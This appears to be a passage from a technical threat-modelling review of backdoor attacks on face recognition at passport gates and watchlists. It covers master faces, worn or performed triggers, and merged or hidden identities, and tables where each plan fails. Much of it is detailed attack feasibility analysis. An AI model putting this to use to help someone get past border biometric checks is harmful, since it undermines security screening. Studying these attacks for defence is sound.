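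| One face matching many people (master face) | s(m, r) > t for nearly every r | Works with almost any passport | Backfires on a watchlist, where the face matches the people listed |
| Two people merged into one | s(a, r_b) > t and s(b, r_a) > t | Works in both directions | Either person can set off the other's watchlist alert |
| A wanted person missed (hidden identity) | s(a, r_a) ≤ t | Harmful, since she fails against her own passport | Works, and is the usual watchlist goal |

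The attacker's narrowest goal is to pass as one chosen person. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik et al., 2024) sets up such a backdoor by choosing a trigger, an impostor and a victim. The trigger is meant to work only for the impostor, so a tester who stumbled on it would probably notice nothing. But whoever plants the backdoor has to know who both people are before training ends. An all-to-one backdoor requires knowing only the victim in advance, because any traveller can use it, and it would suit a smuggler who doesn't yet know his clients.

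*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) defines the merged and hidden identities in the last two rows, neither of which needs a trigger. Once a planter has merged two people, any photo of one matches any photo of the other, so one of them could use the other's passport at a border. Once a planter has hidden a person, two photos of her no longer match. The paper's example of hiding involves an airport camera system that looks for people of interest.

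A wanted traveller often faces a passport check and a watchlist search on the same trip. If both use the same extractor, neither a hiding backdoor nor a merging backdoor gets her past both. A hiding backdoor lets her escape the watchlist, but she fails to match her own passport and an officer steps in. A merging backdoor lets her pass with an accomplice's passport, but her face still matches her own photo on the watchlist. Combining the two doesn't help much, because merging requires the extractor to place all her photos close to his, while hiding requires it to place them far from each other. If the two checks use different extractors, she can get past both, but the planter has to compromise both networks.

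### One face for every passport

A master face would be the most valuable of these at a passport gate. Its owner could use a passport borrowed or stolen after the network was in use, and whoever planted the backdoor would never need a photo of the passport's holder. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) built a backdoor for this purpose in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*. As far as they knew, it was the first for open-set face verification.

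Their system is a single network F that takes two face images and outputs 1 for the same person or 0 for different people. Identical branches turn each image into features, and further trained layers compare the features. The attacker has full control of training and wants

F(m, r) = 1

for every image m of the chosen person and every reference photo r, with correct answers for all other pairs. Since the trigger is a person's own face, she has nothing to take off at a gate. The attack also worked with photos of her that the planter had not used in training.

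Guo and colleagues measured success over one attempt and over three. If a method works half the time, an attacker who gets three independent tries will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. At a gate, however, an officer may step in after the first failure. Guo's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), presents the attack again, and one of its master faces is his supervisor's.

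Even without a backdoor, the network accepted the master faces in 0.55% to 3.2% of cases, depending on the test. The lower figure is eleven times the 0.05% false match rate that the EU's Entry/Exit System rules allow. So Guo and colleagues attacked a much weaker recogniser than a border agency should accept.

The way the network compares faces matters more. Many current systems, including the one that Le Roux and colleagues assembled, compare embeddings with a fixed formula such as cosine similarity. They have no trained comparison layers in which to hide a backdoor, so a master face would have to work through its embedding alone, and the geometry makes that difficult. Let e₁ to eₙ be the embeddings of a large number of passport photos and m the embedding of the master face, all with length 1. Then

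(average of m · eᵢ)² ≤ average of eᵢ · eⱼ

where the left side averages over the photos and the right side over all pairs of photos. In Apila's tests, images of different people had an average similarity of 0.015. No single embedding could then average more than √0.015, or about 0.12, against all of them.

With a threshold of 0.40, a face that matched every passport would need an average similarity of at least 0.40 to them. Strangers would then have an average similarity of at least 0.16 to one another, about ten times what Apila measured, and a buyer who can see similarity scores could notice the difference. A face could still match some passports, which is consistent with the attempts by Le Roux and colleagues, which peaked at 15.2%. Buyers should therefore ask the vendor whether a fixed formula or another trained network produces the match score.

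### The immigration scenario in FaceHack

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) describes an attack at an automated border gate. An outside provider trains the recogniser. The attacker adds training images of people making a particular facial expression, such as a smile, and labels them all as one target person. The recogniser performs well when the buyer tests it on images the provider has never seen. When a traveller later makes the expression at the gate, the recogniser identifies her as the target.

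Outsourcing is the most realistic part of the scenario. The attacker also needs to know the target during training, because the target is one of the network's labels. This is plausible if he picks an accomplice in advance.

The private test is a less convincing premise. It misses a backdoor only if the test images don't contain the trigger, which is a safe assumption for an odd pair of glasses but not for a smile. In the FaceHack scenario, the attacker trains the network on expressionless faces and uses the trigger expression only in the mislabelled images. A buyer whose private images included ordinary smiles would find that the network gave many smiling people the same name. An agency that tested only on passport-style portraits could miss this, while one that used pictures from its own gates probably would not. The backdoor would also cause trouble in service by misidentifying honest travellers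 who smiled.

Sarkar and colleagues chose expressions because a traveller may have to remove hats and glasses and clear hair from her face, but typically gets no instructions about her expression. Zehavi and colleagues also expect travellers to have to remove accessories. Neither paper cites a border agency's rules for these claims, and practice may differ between gates, so anyone writing a threat model should check what the signs, screens and staff at the gate in question tell travellers to do. An agency could easily ask for a neutral expression, but it would need software to enforce this at an unattended gate.

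The weakest premise is that a checkpoint uses the kind of network attacked in FaceHack. That network sorts faces into ten identities it learned in training, and the attack makes it pick the wrong one. A passport gate instead compares faces that were not in its network's training data. The best success rate for a natural expression in FaceHack, 90% on ten test images, applies to choosing among ten identities, so it can't serve as an estimate for a gate.

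For the plan to work at a gate, the attacker would have to make the network give every face with the expression an embedding close to that of the target's passport photo. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether closed-set attacks still work after this kind of change. The attacks worked in basic classification but performed poorly in open-set recognition. To improve them, the researchers designed a new loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors during training. A dishonest trainer could use such a function, but a company that only supplies photos could not.

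The scenario in FaceHack applies better to a door that opens for a fixed list of staff than to a passport gate. Airports also have such doors, and a threat model for one of them could keep most of the scenario.

### Why the passport photo needs the trigger too

In an open-set extractor, an all-to-one backdoor gives every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding, which we can call c. Any traveller who shows the trigger at the gate produces an embedding close to c. Her accomplice's ordinary passport photo, r, produces an embedding that depends on his face, and nothing in the backdoor brings it close to c. The usual result is therefore

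s(T(x), r) ≤ t, but s(T(x), T(r)) > t.

The gate opens only if the accomplice's passport photo also contains the trigger. For this reason, the main scenario of Le Roux and colleagues needs an insider who enrols while displaying the trigger, and they measure success on pairs of different people who both display it. The name "all-to-one" is slightly misleading, because anyone with the trigger matches anyone else with it, and the accomplice is the "one" only because his photo is on file.

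A planter who knew the accomplice before training could instead use ordinary photos of him to try to tie the trigger to his natural face. The passport photo would then not need anything unusual in it. The results of Voth and colleagues give reason to doubt that standard closed-set methods would achieve this, but they don't rule it out for a trainer with better methods.

An attacker doesn't have to forge a passport to control its reference photo. The accomplice can apply for a genuine passport in his own name, and the passport office only has to accept one unusual photo. Morphing relies on the same opportunity. Zehavi and colleagues consider it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls the reference photos, because a passport is a state document and difficult to forge. This is true of a finished passport, whose signature covers the photo, but the accomplice submits his photo before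 the passport is issued.

Such a photo can be useful to an attacker even if the network has no backdoor. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, designed the wearable mask that Le Roux and colleagues included in their study. One person enrols while wearing it, and others who wear it can then pass as that person. As with morphing, the attack requires computation only to prepare the enrolled face. Chen, Shen and colleagues argue that poisoning the training data is "far from feasible" because attackers often don't know which system they face. This is a fair point about outsiders but not about a company that supplies the system's data. A passport office that keeps odd photos out of its files protects the gates against both kinds of attacker.

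#### Taking passport and visa photos

An applicant who sends in his own photo can edit it, or retake it until it looks acceptable. If an official takes the photo, the applicant has to display the trigger in front of someone who can ask him to remove it. Taking photos in person is therefore a defence against all-to-one backdoors, even if nobody knows the network has one. It takes applicants time, however, and the official still has to notice that something is out of place.

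Automatic quality checks are a poor substitute. When Le Roux and colleagues added one to their system, the check let through 70% to 90% of faces with a trigger, depending on the trigger. The software scores how suitable a face image is for recognition, and a face with a small added pattern can still be easy to recognise. Passport offices may use stricter software, but they should test it on photos with added objects and patterns before relying on it.

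Photo rules also weaken the FaceHack idea. In an open-set version, the accomplice would have to make the trigger expression in his passport photo as well as at the gate. Many passport authorities ask for a neutral expression with the mouth closed, so a broad smile should fail at the application stage, though slightly narrowed eyes might be accepted.

The time between the two photos is another problem for the attacker. Le Roux and colleagues tested an everyday object as a trigger with a real camera, photographing ten people over two days. About 70% of attempts got through the whole system when both images came from the same day, but only about 20% did when they came from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changed conditions such as lighting. A passport photo can be years old and come from a different camera, so a passport gate is closer to the different-day test. The exact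 figures are unreliable because the test covered only ten people and one object, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

Agencies also get reference photos from visa applications, first registrations and earlier crossings. If an unattended camera takes some of these photos, a passport office's strict photo rules don't protect them. An agency should apply the same rules to every image it may later use as a reference, or keep images from less controlled cameras out of the gallery.

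An agency could use the backdoor to search for accomplices. Because all photos with the trigger match each other, two accomplices in the same database would look like one person with two names. The agency could compare its stored photos with one another and have someone examine the unexpected matches. It would have to use the extractor from the gates, because a clean extractor would correctly treat the accomplices as different people. The search would miss an accomplice who was the only one in the database, and in a large database it would also produce many innocent matches to sort through.

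### The document, the camera and the people

The impostor also needs a valid document belonging to the person the system will mistake him for. For an all-to-one backdoor, this is the accomplice's passport, which the accomplice must not report as lost. Only one traveller at a time can carry the passport, although research papers describe this attack as open to any number of people. Each traveller has to return it before the next can travel, and a system that records entries and exits may show the accomplice entering a country twice without leaving. If the checkpoint searches a passenger gallery without asking for a document, the accomplice has to be among the expected passengers instead.

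The owner of a master face could try a stolen passport, but it stops working once its holder reports the theft and the report reaches the gate. A merged pair is more dependable, because the passport's holder can cooperate for as long as the document is valid.

Gates with a fixed camera position and good lighting make honest travelers easier to match, but they can also make a trigger easier to reproduce. Telling travelers to remove accessories is a stronger obstacle to worn triggers, if a person or system enforces it. It does nothing against the identity-merging and identity-hiding attacks that Zehavi and colleagues designed to work on natural images, without accessories or control over pose and lighting.

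After a successful match, an officer may not look at the passport photo. If one does, resemblance matters. Zehavi and colleagues merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson to show that the network would accept two very different faces as the same person, though no officer would. A planter who also wanted to fool officers would merge two people who look alike. An all-to-one backdoor gives him less choice of pairs, because every client has to pass as the same accomplice, whatever their age or sex.

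Fingerprints are the strongest of these checks against impersonation because they don't depend on the face network, but they work only if the agency already has prints from the passport's real holder. If an impostor is the first person to register with that passport, the agency has nothing to compare her prints with and stores them under the holder's name. The holder would then fail the fingerprint check when he next travelled, unless the agency had already noticed the problem by searching for the impostor's prints under other names. Many travellers, including citizens returning home, may never give fingerprints at the gate, so a threat model has to state which groups this check covers.

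### Where each plan is most likely to fail

The last column gives the weakest point for a planter who has already delivered a tampered network. "Prints" means fingerprints the agency already holds.

| Goal | Reference photo | Document | Camera and accessories | Officer and fingerprints | Most likely to fail at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen person, with a trigger | Ordinary photo of the victim | The victim's passport, not reported missing | A worn trigger may have to come off | An officer may notice a poor likeness; the victim's prints expose the impostor | The comparison, because closed-set methods transfer poorly to new photos |
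| All-to-one | The accomplice's photo, with the trigger in it | The accomplice's genuine passport, for one traveller at a time | The trigger has to work in two photos, perhaps years apart | An officer may notice a poor likeness; the accomplice's prints expose the traveller | The passport or visa photo |
| Master face | Any ordinary photo | Almost any passport, until its holder reports it | Nothing to remove | An officer may notice a poor likeness; the holder's prints expose the traveller | The comparison, if a fixed formula produces the score |
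| Two people merged | Ordinary photos of both | The partner's genuine passport | Nothing to remove | An officer may miss the swap if the two look alike; the partner's prints expose it | Fingerprints, or an officer's look at the photo where there are none |
| Wanted person hidden from a watchlist | The agency's own photo of her, which she doesn't control | Her own passport can raise an alert by name | Nothing to remove | A failed passport match brings an officer; prints on the watchlist expose her | The passport check, if it uses the same extractor |

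## Judging triggers that a traveller wears or performs

Researchers have tried glasses, stickers, scarves, smiles and makeup as triggers, and they often report success rates above 90%. Those figures are hard to apply to a border gate because nearly all of them come from closed-set networks, which pick a name from a fixed list. A trigger's usefulness to a traveller depends on whether it still works when the gate's camera captures it, whether the gate allows it, whether an officer would notice it, and whether an innocent traveller could set it off by accident. Most published experiments address only the first of these conditions.

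### Glasses and everyday objects

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) were the first to show that altered training data alone could make a network respond to a real object. They trained networks to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames, after adding a few mislabelled images of faces with glasses. In their threat model, the attacker knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data. The backdoored networks were 97.5% to 98.0% accurate on ordinary faces, compared with 97.8% for a clean network, so an accuracy test could not reveal the backdoor.

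Five friends then wore a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses, and the researchers photographed each of them from five angles. They tested each person on a network trained without that person's photos, as would be the case for a smuggler's client. The sunglasses worked in every photo of two people and less reliably for the other three. The reading glasses were weaker, but they worked in at least one in five photos of each person. Chen and colleagues call this a severe threat because each person has an angle that works. That concern is fair for a door that allows unlimited attempts, but a traveller who succeeds one time in five will usually face an officer before succeeding. On the other hand, some of the photos showed little more than the side of the glasses, and a gate's camera normally gets a much better view.

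The attack still worked when the researchers started with a network trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the altered data. Sunglasses drawn onto photos succeeded 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the amount of altered data.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven real objects in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*: dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without the objects, and trained three kinds of network to tell the ten people apart. Six of the objects worked as triggers between 81% and 100% of the time. The earrings worked 58% to 85% of the time, and they reduced ordinary accuracy so much (to 63% in one network) that a buyer would have noticed.

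The earrings failed because of their position. A map of what the networks responded to showed that they relied on the middle of the face and made little use of its edges. When the researchers used editing software to move the earrings onto the face, the earrings' success rate rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses off the face, the sunglasses' rate fell from 99% to 81%. Cropping the picture tightly around the face should make objects beside it even less useful as triggers, so operators of gates that do this can concentrate their rules and staff checks on what is on the face.

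Ordinary accuracy held up in one of the three networks, but some objects lowered it by nine or ten percentage points in the other two, so the paper is generous in calling the effect negligible. Unlike in the smaller test, the volunteers who wore the objects in the test photos had also worn them in the training photos, so the results don't show how well the trigger works for someone who hadn't. In a further experiment, the researchers mixed their volunteers with 65 public figures and made one of the public figures the target. Five of the six remaining objects still worked at least 85% of the time, and the tape's success rate fell to 68%. The attacker had never photographed this target, but the wearers were still the same ten people.

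### What the camera does to a trigger

Wenger and colleagues also blurred and compressed their test photos and added noise to them. The sunglasses and the bandana still triggered the backdoor even when the pictures were so poor that the network misidentified ordinary faces. With some of the smaller objects, the trigger became less reliable as ordinary recognition got worse. Walk-through checkpoints therefore can't rely on poor image quality as a defence, since it may cause honest travellers to be misidentified before it hinders the attacker.

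Whether a trigger works depends more on its position than on picture quality. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) took a backdoored network published by other researchers and gradually altered its trigger, a square pattern. The network covered 2,622 people and was about 75% accurate on ordinary photos, three percentage points below the original without the backdoor. With the exact trigger in place, it identified 89% of those people, and nearly everyone outside that group, as the target.

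Moving the square or covering part of it weakened the attack most. Shrinking it reduced the success rate more than enlarging it did. Darkening or brightening it also lowered the rate. Sharpening had almost no effect, and compressing the picture usually changed the rate by no more than one percentage point. The trigger was still fairly robust, because no change too slight for a person to see brought the success rate below 50%.

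Eight volunteers then held a printed copy of the square beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square worked about as often as the digital version, but a frame on the screen showed the volunteers where to hold it. A traveller at a gate would have to position it from memory. The network's confidence scores were also generally lower when the trigger was a real object. That made no difference in this experiment, which counted the highest-scoring name whatever its score. At a gate the score has to clear a threshold, so a small drop could turn a match into a failure.

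Neither study measured the effect of time between photos, which sharply weakened the trigger in the camera test by Le Roux and colleagues.

### Smiles and makeup

*FaceHack* provides limited evidence for its expression triggers. Sarkar and colleagues used a public set of celebrity photos, trained a network on ten people, and tested each expression on only ten images. When they altered more of the training data, the backdoor worked for nine smiles, eight slightly open mouths, seven raised eyebrows and six pairs of narrowed eyes. When they altered less, it worked for seven, three, four and seven, respectively. Narrowed eyes probably did better with less altered data by chance. With ten images, even nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

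Ordinary accuracy was between 86% and 96% on 50 photos. The clean networks in the study by Wenger and colleagues, which also had to tell ten people apart, reached 99% or 100%. The two sets of photos differ, but a recogniser that misidentifies one photo in twenty with only ten people to choose from is a poor model of a border system.

Sarkar and colleagues had more success with photo-editing app filters that make a face look older or younger, or add makeup or a smile. These triggers worked 58% to 95% of the time. The filters suit websites where people upload their own pictures, but at a gate the agency's camera takes the picture and the traveller can't edit it. In a 2022 journal version, they add that the attacks can work on real-time systems, but working in real time does not solve the open-set problem.

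Makeup is harder to rule out. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to repaint training photos in particular makeup styles and labelled the results as the target. The attack worked 96.0% of the time on average in networks trained to recognise 62 people, and 99.8% in networks trained to recognise 270. Accuracy on ordinary photos changed by less than half a percentage point.

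The full version of the attack requires more access than the paper says, which is only the ability to query the network and alter part of its data. The attacker also checks on the network while it is training and replaces the altered images with better ones. A supplier who delivers one batch of photos can't do this. In a simpler version without the replacements, the attack still worked 95.4% and 99.7% of the time, but average accuracy on the 62 people fell from 89.0% to 85.1%, enough for a careful buyer to ask questions.

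Software applied all the makeup in both the training and test photos, so the results don't show whether a traveller could reproduce the style closely enough by hand, or whether it would look the same under airport lighting. *From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on defences, illustrates the attack with one person wearing makeup to pass as one other person. But Sun and colleagues altered photos from across the training set, so anyone who wears the makeup can use their trigger.

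The table collects the closed-set results. The figures in brackets are for clean networks.

| Trigger and study | People the network knew | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sunglasses, Chen and colleagues | 1,283 | 100% for two of five wearers, lower for three | 97.5–98.0% (97.8%) |
| Six objects on the face, Wenger and colleagues | 10 | 81–100% | 90–100% (99–100%) |
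| Earrings, Wenger and colleagues | 10 | 58–85% | 63–92% (99–100%) |
| Square pattern, Pasquini and Böhme | 2,622 | 89% | about 75% (about 78%) |
| Natural expressions, Sarkar and colleagues | 10 | 30–90% | 86–96% |
| Digital makeup, Sun and colleagues | 62 | 96.0% | 89.4% (89.0%) |
| Digital makeup, Sun and colleagues | 270 | 99.8% | 98.4% (98.7%) |

### When the network compares strangers

A trigger is harder to make work at a gate than in a closed-set network, because the match has to clear a threshold, not just beat the other names on a list. To measure the difference, Voth and colleagues planted backdoors in four well-known face recognition networks in the conventional way, training each network to tell 5 to 100 people apart, then used them for open-set comparison.

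They report false non-match rates for ordinary photos and for photos with the trigger, both at a fixed false match rate. For photos with the trigger, the false non-match rate is the share of attempts that fail to match the target, so the attacker wants it to be low. The figures below are for a false match rate of 0.1% and for ArcFace, the network in which the triggers generally worked best, trained on 100 people and tested on the WebFace photo set.

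| Trigger | Genuine pairs rejected | Trigger attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses added digitally | 57.2% | 22.6% |
| Hat | 52.3% | 27.0% |
| Red square | 65.6% | 34.8% |
| Real sunglasses | 51.2% | 53.5% |

Older European guidelines allow automated gates to reject up to 5% of genuine pairs at this false match rate. These networks rejected more than half. The lowest rejection rate across all the networks, triggers and photo sets was about 35%. An agency that ran any reasonable accuracy test would send such a product back, whether or not it suspected a backdoor.

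Real sunglasses also did much worse than digital ones. At a stricter false match rate of 0.01%, attempts with real sunglasses failed 81.3% of the time. At a false match rate of 10%, which no border agency would accept, they failed only 3.6% of the time. A strict threshold therefore protects against a badly made backdoor as well as ordinary impostors, and a success rate means little unless the paper also gives the false match rate.

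Altered data alone may still be able to backdoor an open-set extractor. A hundred people is a tiny training set for a network that has to compare strangers, which probably explains some of the damage to ordinary accuracy. With digital sunglasses, for example, ArcFace rejected 96.4% of genuine pairs when trained on five people and 57.2% when trained on a hundred. A commercial extractor learns from far more people. Le Roux and colleagues' attacks worked with altered data alone, but their task was also easier. They needed two photos with the trigger to match each other, while Voth and colleagues wanted the trigger to make a photo match a particular person.

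Voth and colleagues designed their own loss function to get better results. Dane, one of the co-authors, explains in a bachelor's thesis, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023), that one part of the function rewards the network for behaving normally when there is no trigger, and the other rewards it for the hidden behaviour when there is one. Dane describes the resulting attack as highly effective on open-set systems, but only someone who controls the training can use it.

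### The innocent traveller who smiles

A trigger that many people display by chance is a problem for the attacker. If an open-set extractor has an all-to-one backdoor, an honest traveller who happens to show the trigger at the gate will not match her own passport photo, unless that photo shows the trigger too.

Let *f* be the normal false non-match rate, *q* the share of travellers who show the trigger by accident, and *s* the chance that it works when they do. The gate then rejects this share of honest travellers:

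*f* + *qs*(1 − *f*)

Suppose a group of gates handles 10,000 travellers a day with a normal false non-match rate of 1%, so 100 people fail to match on an ordinary day. If the trigger is a smile that works 90% of the time, and one traveller in ten smiles at the camera (an invented but reasonable share), about 990 people fail every day, and the agency calls the vendor within a week. If someone on the watchlist is also smiling in the stored photo, and that photo sets off the backdoor, about 900 innocent travellers a day match that person.

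A trigger that only one traveller in 50,000 shows by chance would cause one extra failure every five or six days, among more than 500 ordinary ones, so nobody would notice it in the statistics. A test on 5,000 photos taken at the gates would include about 500 smiles, but would have only about a 10% chance of including this trigger even once. If the trigger did appear, the tester would probably attribute that one failure to chance.

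The formula also gives a rough limit on how common a trigger can be. In one of Apila's tests, a clean extractor rejected 0.66% of genuine pairs, and the rules for the Entry/Exit System require less than 1%. That extractor would exceed 1% if more than about one traveller in 260 showed a trigger that works 90% of the time, provided the agency measures the rate on travellers who look and behave as they do at the gate.

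The attacker wants a trigger that is rare among travellers, but an officer may remember an unusual feature on a face, and the traveller has to reproduce it accurately. The attacker can get around this by using a particular version of a common object, such as one specific pair of glasses. When Chen and colleagues tried other glasses on their backdoored networks, none of them set off the backdoor. A buyer could test thousands of people in glasses and never include the right pair. But the trigger can't be too specific. The extractor may receive a face image only about a hundred pixels wide, in which many pairs of glasses look alike, and a network that responded only to an exact match in small details would often miss the real trigger under different lighting.

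A defender with more access can search for the trigger instead of waiting to encounter it. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for doing this. For one compromised network, the right object was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything.

A backdoored network can give the attacker's chosen output without any trigger if it was inaccurate to begin with. Pasquini and Böhme found that almost all of their backdoored network's mistakes were misidentifications as the target. They saw the same pattern in an age-estimation network whose clean version was right only about 55% of the time. With the trigger completely covered, the backdoored version still put at least 40% of faces in the attacker's chosen age group. A careful attacker therefore needs an accurate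 network to keep the backdoor hidden, and a buyer should check whether the errors concentrate on one output as well as how many there are. In an open-set system, a similar fault might show up as a cluster of poor-quality photos of different people that all match one another.

### How each kind of trigger fares

The answers below assume an all-to-one backdoor and a gate with a fixed camera. Whether a trigger is "allowed" depends on the gate's rules and on whether anyone enforces them.

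| Trigger | Does it survive the camera? | Is it allowed at the gate? | Would an officer notice it? | Could an innocent traveller set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses or a bandana | Yes in closed-set tests; real sunglasses often failed in open-set ones | Not where travellers have to uncover their faces | Yes | Rarely, if only one style works |
| Reading glasses | Sometimes, depending on the wearer | Depends on the gate | Probably not | Rarely, if only one style works |
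| Stickers or tape on the face | Yes in closed-set tests, though less reliably for tape | Not if staff enforce a rule about a clear face | Yes | Rarely |
| Temporary tattoo | Yes in closed-set tests | Hard to forbid, since it may look permanent | Perhaps, without suspecting anything | Rarely |
| Earrings | Poorly | Usually | No | Often, if any earrings work |
| Smile or other expression | Weak evidence, from ten test images | Yes, unless the gate asks for a neutral face | No | Constantly |
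| Makeup | Unknown for real makeup | Yes | Probably not | Depends on how unusual the style is |

The objects that work best as triggers in laboratory tests are mostly the easiest to ban at a gate. Sunglasses and bandanas cover much of the face, which helps the network learn them but also gives an officer an obvious reason to ask for their removal. At an unattended gate, an officer's likely reaction matters little, because a successful match does not call anyone over.

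A gate can hardly stop travellers from smiling, but so many of them smile that a backdoor triggered by a smile would be set off by accident often enough to be discovered. A less common expression would cause fewer accidental activations, but the traveller would have to hold it for the camera, and a passport office might reject an accomplice's photo that showed it.

Makeup and temporary tattoos deserve more attention than they have had. Rules about accessories don't cover them, an official who takes a passport photo has little reason to object to ordinary makeup, and a style can be uncommon without looking strange. No one has yet tested real makeup on an open-set extractor with the two photos taken months apart. Until someone does, a threat model should list makeup as possible but unproven, and should not apply the 99.8% from the digital experiment to it.

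## Judging backdoors tied to particular people

Some backdoors need no trigger, because the attacker's condition is a person's identity. The hidden and merged identities that Zehavi and colleagues studied are of this kind. They call a hidden person a *shattered class*, because two photos of her no longer match, and two people who match each other *merged classes*. ("Class" is the usual machine-learning word for a category, here all the photos of one person.)

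### The two definitions

Write M for the recogniser before tampering and M̂ for the same recogniser afterwards. Each takes two images and outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. E stands for the average over ordinary photos, with no editing and no control over pose or lighting. To hide a person c, the planter wants

E[M̂(x₁, x₂)] ≈ 0, where x₁ and x₂ are different photos of c.

To merge two people a and b, he wants

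E[M̂(x₁, x₂)] ≈ 1, where x₁ is a photo of a and x₂ is a photo of b.

In both cases he also wants the recogniser to treat everyone else as before:

E[M̂(x₁, x₂)] ≈ E[M(x₁, x₂)], where x₁ and x₂ are photos of other people.

That last condition is too loose. Two photos drawn at random from a large population nearly always show different people, so the average barely reflects whether honest travellers still match their own passports. A threat model should instead require both error rates to stay about the same. The condition also omits comparisons between the hidden person and strangers, which matter in a watchlist search because a hidden person who starts matching innocent people could draw attention to the backdoor.

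Hiding gets a wanted person past a watchlist camera and stops an agency from linking sightings of her by different cameras. It could also let her register under a second name, because a face search for existing records would miss her first record. Merging lets one partner travel on the other's passport. Zehavi and colleagues point out that it can also falsely place someone at a scene, since the system would record a sighting of one partner as a sighting of the other.

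### Why other people are hardly affected

FaceNet, the recogniser in these experiments, turns each photo of a face into 512 numbers, which define an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. The arrows for one person's photos point in roughly the same direction and form a narrow cone. The space has room for a huge number of cones that are all nearly at right angles to one another, whereas a flat page has room for very few.

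The squared cosine between two random directions in such a space averages 1/512. Their similarity is therefore typically about 0.04, positive or negative, which puts them within two or three degrees of a right angle. Measured by squared length, one person's direction accounts for about 0.2% of a typical stranger's embedding. A change confined to one person's cone therefore hardly moves the stranger's embedding, and the stranger's photos still match each other.

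This argument is weaker for relatives and lookalikes, whose cones lie closer together. A hidden woman's sister might start to fail at gates too, though one traveller's repeated failures would hardly stand out among the routine ones. Merging also distorts the geometry more than hiding does, because the merged cone is wider than either original, so more of the partners' photos end up too far apart to match.

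Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, found that the embeddings of several leading pretrained recognisers lie close to a space with fewer than 512 dimensions, and that the attack works less well on them. They also propose a way for the attacker to overcome this, so a buyer shouldn't count on this weakness in the attack as protection.

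### What the experiments found

Zehavi and colleagues used an open-source version of FaceNet with two sets of weights, one trained on the VGGFace2 photo collection and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They measured ordinary accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. The people they hid or merged came from a separate collection of celebrity photos. They used nine-tenths of each person's photos to plant the backdoor and tested it on the remaining tenth. They ran each test 100 times.

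The table gives the results for the VGGFace2 weights, with which the clean model was 99.35% accurate.

| Backdoor | How often it worked | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| One random person hidden | 97.41% | 99.32% |
| One of ten chosen celebrities hidden | 97.02–98.31% | 99.25–99.38% |
| All ten hidden in the same model | 96.39–97.81% | 98.87% |
| One random pair merged | 94.82% | 99.30% |
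| One of four very dissimilar pairs merged | 98.14–98.47% | 99.23–99.33% |
| All four pairs merged in the same model | 97.91–99.07% | 98.98% |

The highest figure for a single merged pair was 98.47%, for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. With only one backdoor in the model, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points in 12 of the 22 tests, and by at most 0.19 points. An acceptance test on random people would almost never include the people the backdoor affects, so it would measure only these tiny changes.

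Several of these backdoors can coexist in one model. The researchers planted them one after another and treated the model as clean each time, as attackers who didn't know about each other would. Hiding all ten celebrities lowered the success rate for each by no more than about one percentage point. An agency that finds one backdoor therefore can't assume it has found them all, particularly in a public model that several parties have handled.

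The choice of threshold mattered much more for merging than for hiding. In one set of tests, the researchers chose the threshold on a harder collection, in which the pairs of different people look alike. This made the threshold stricter, and merged pairs matched only 77.48% of the time with one set of weights and 67.52% with the other. Hiding became slightly more effective, at about 99.5%. A strict threshold partly defends against impersonation at the passport check but makes a hidden person even harder to find on a watchlist.

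The thresholds in the main tests were probably looser than a border agency's. The researchers chose them to give the fewest errors on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, whereas border rules set a tight limit on false matches. At a gate, merging would probably work less often than in the table, and hiding at least as often. The test is also too small to show whether the backdoor changes the false match rate, because at the 0.05% allowed for the Entry/Exit System, 3,000 pairs of strangers would produce only one or two false matches.

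The tests on celebrity photos were also limited because none compared a passport photo with a gate image taken years later. A merged pair has to match despite those years of ageing, whereas ageing can only help someone who wants to avoid being recognised.

### Who could plant one

An earlier attack of this kind was slow and unreliable. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, altered a finished network by trial and error to make one chosen impostor pass as one chosen target. A couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours. They tried 150 pairs of people and counted 15% as successful, meaning the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time and stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original accuracy on everyone else.

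The attack by Zehavi and colleagues needs no search, no training data and almost no computing power. It changes only the network's last layer, so a dishonest publisher could present the altered model as a version adapted for a special purpose. A vendor who discards and retrains that layer would probably remove the backdoor, but the researchers do not report testing this. They propose a test of the weights that detects their basic attack, and a variant of the attack that evades the test.

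This changes the list of suspects because the method doesn't require training a network on site. An installer or anyone else with the necessary skill could plant the backdoor after the acceptance test if they can read and replace an unprotected model file. A company that only supplies photos could not use this method because it requires access to the model's weights.

### Knowing whose face in advance

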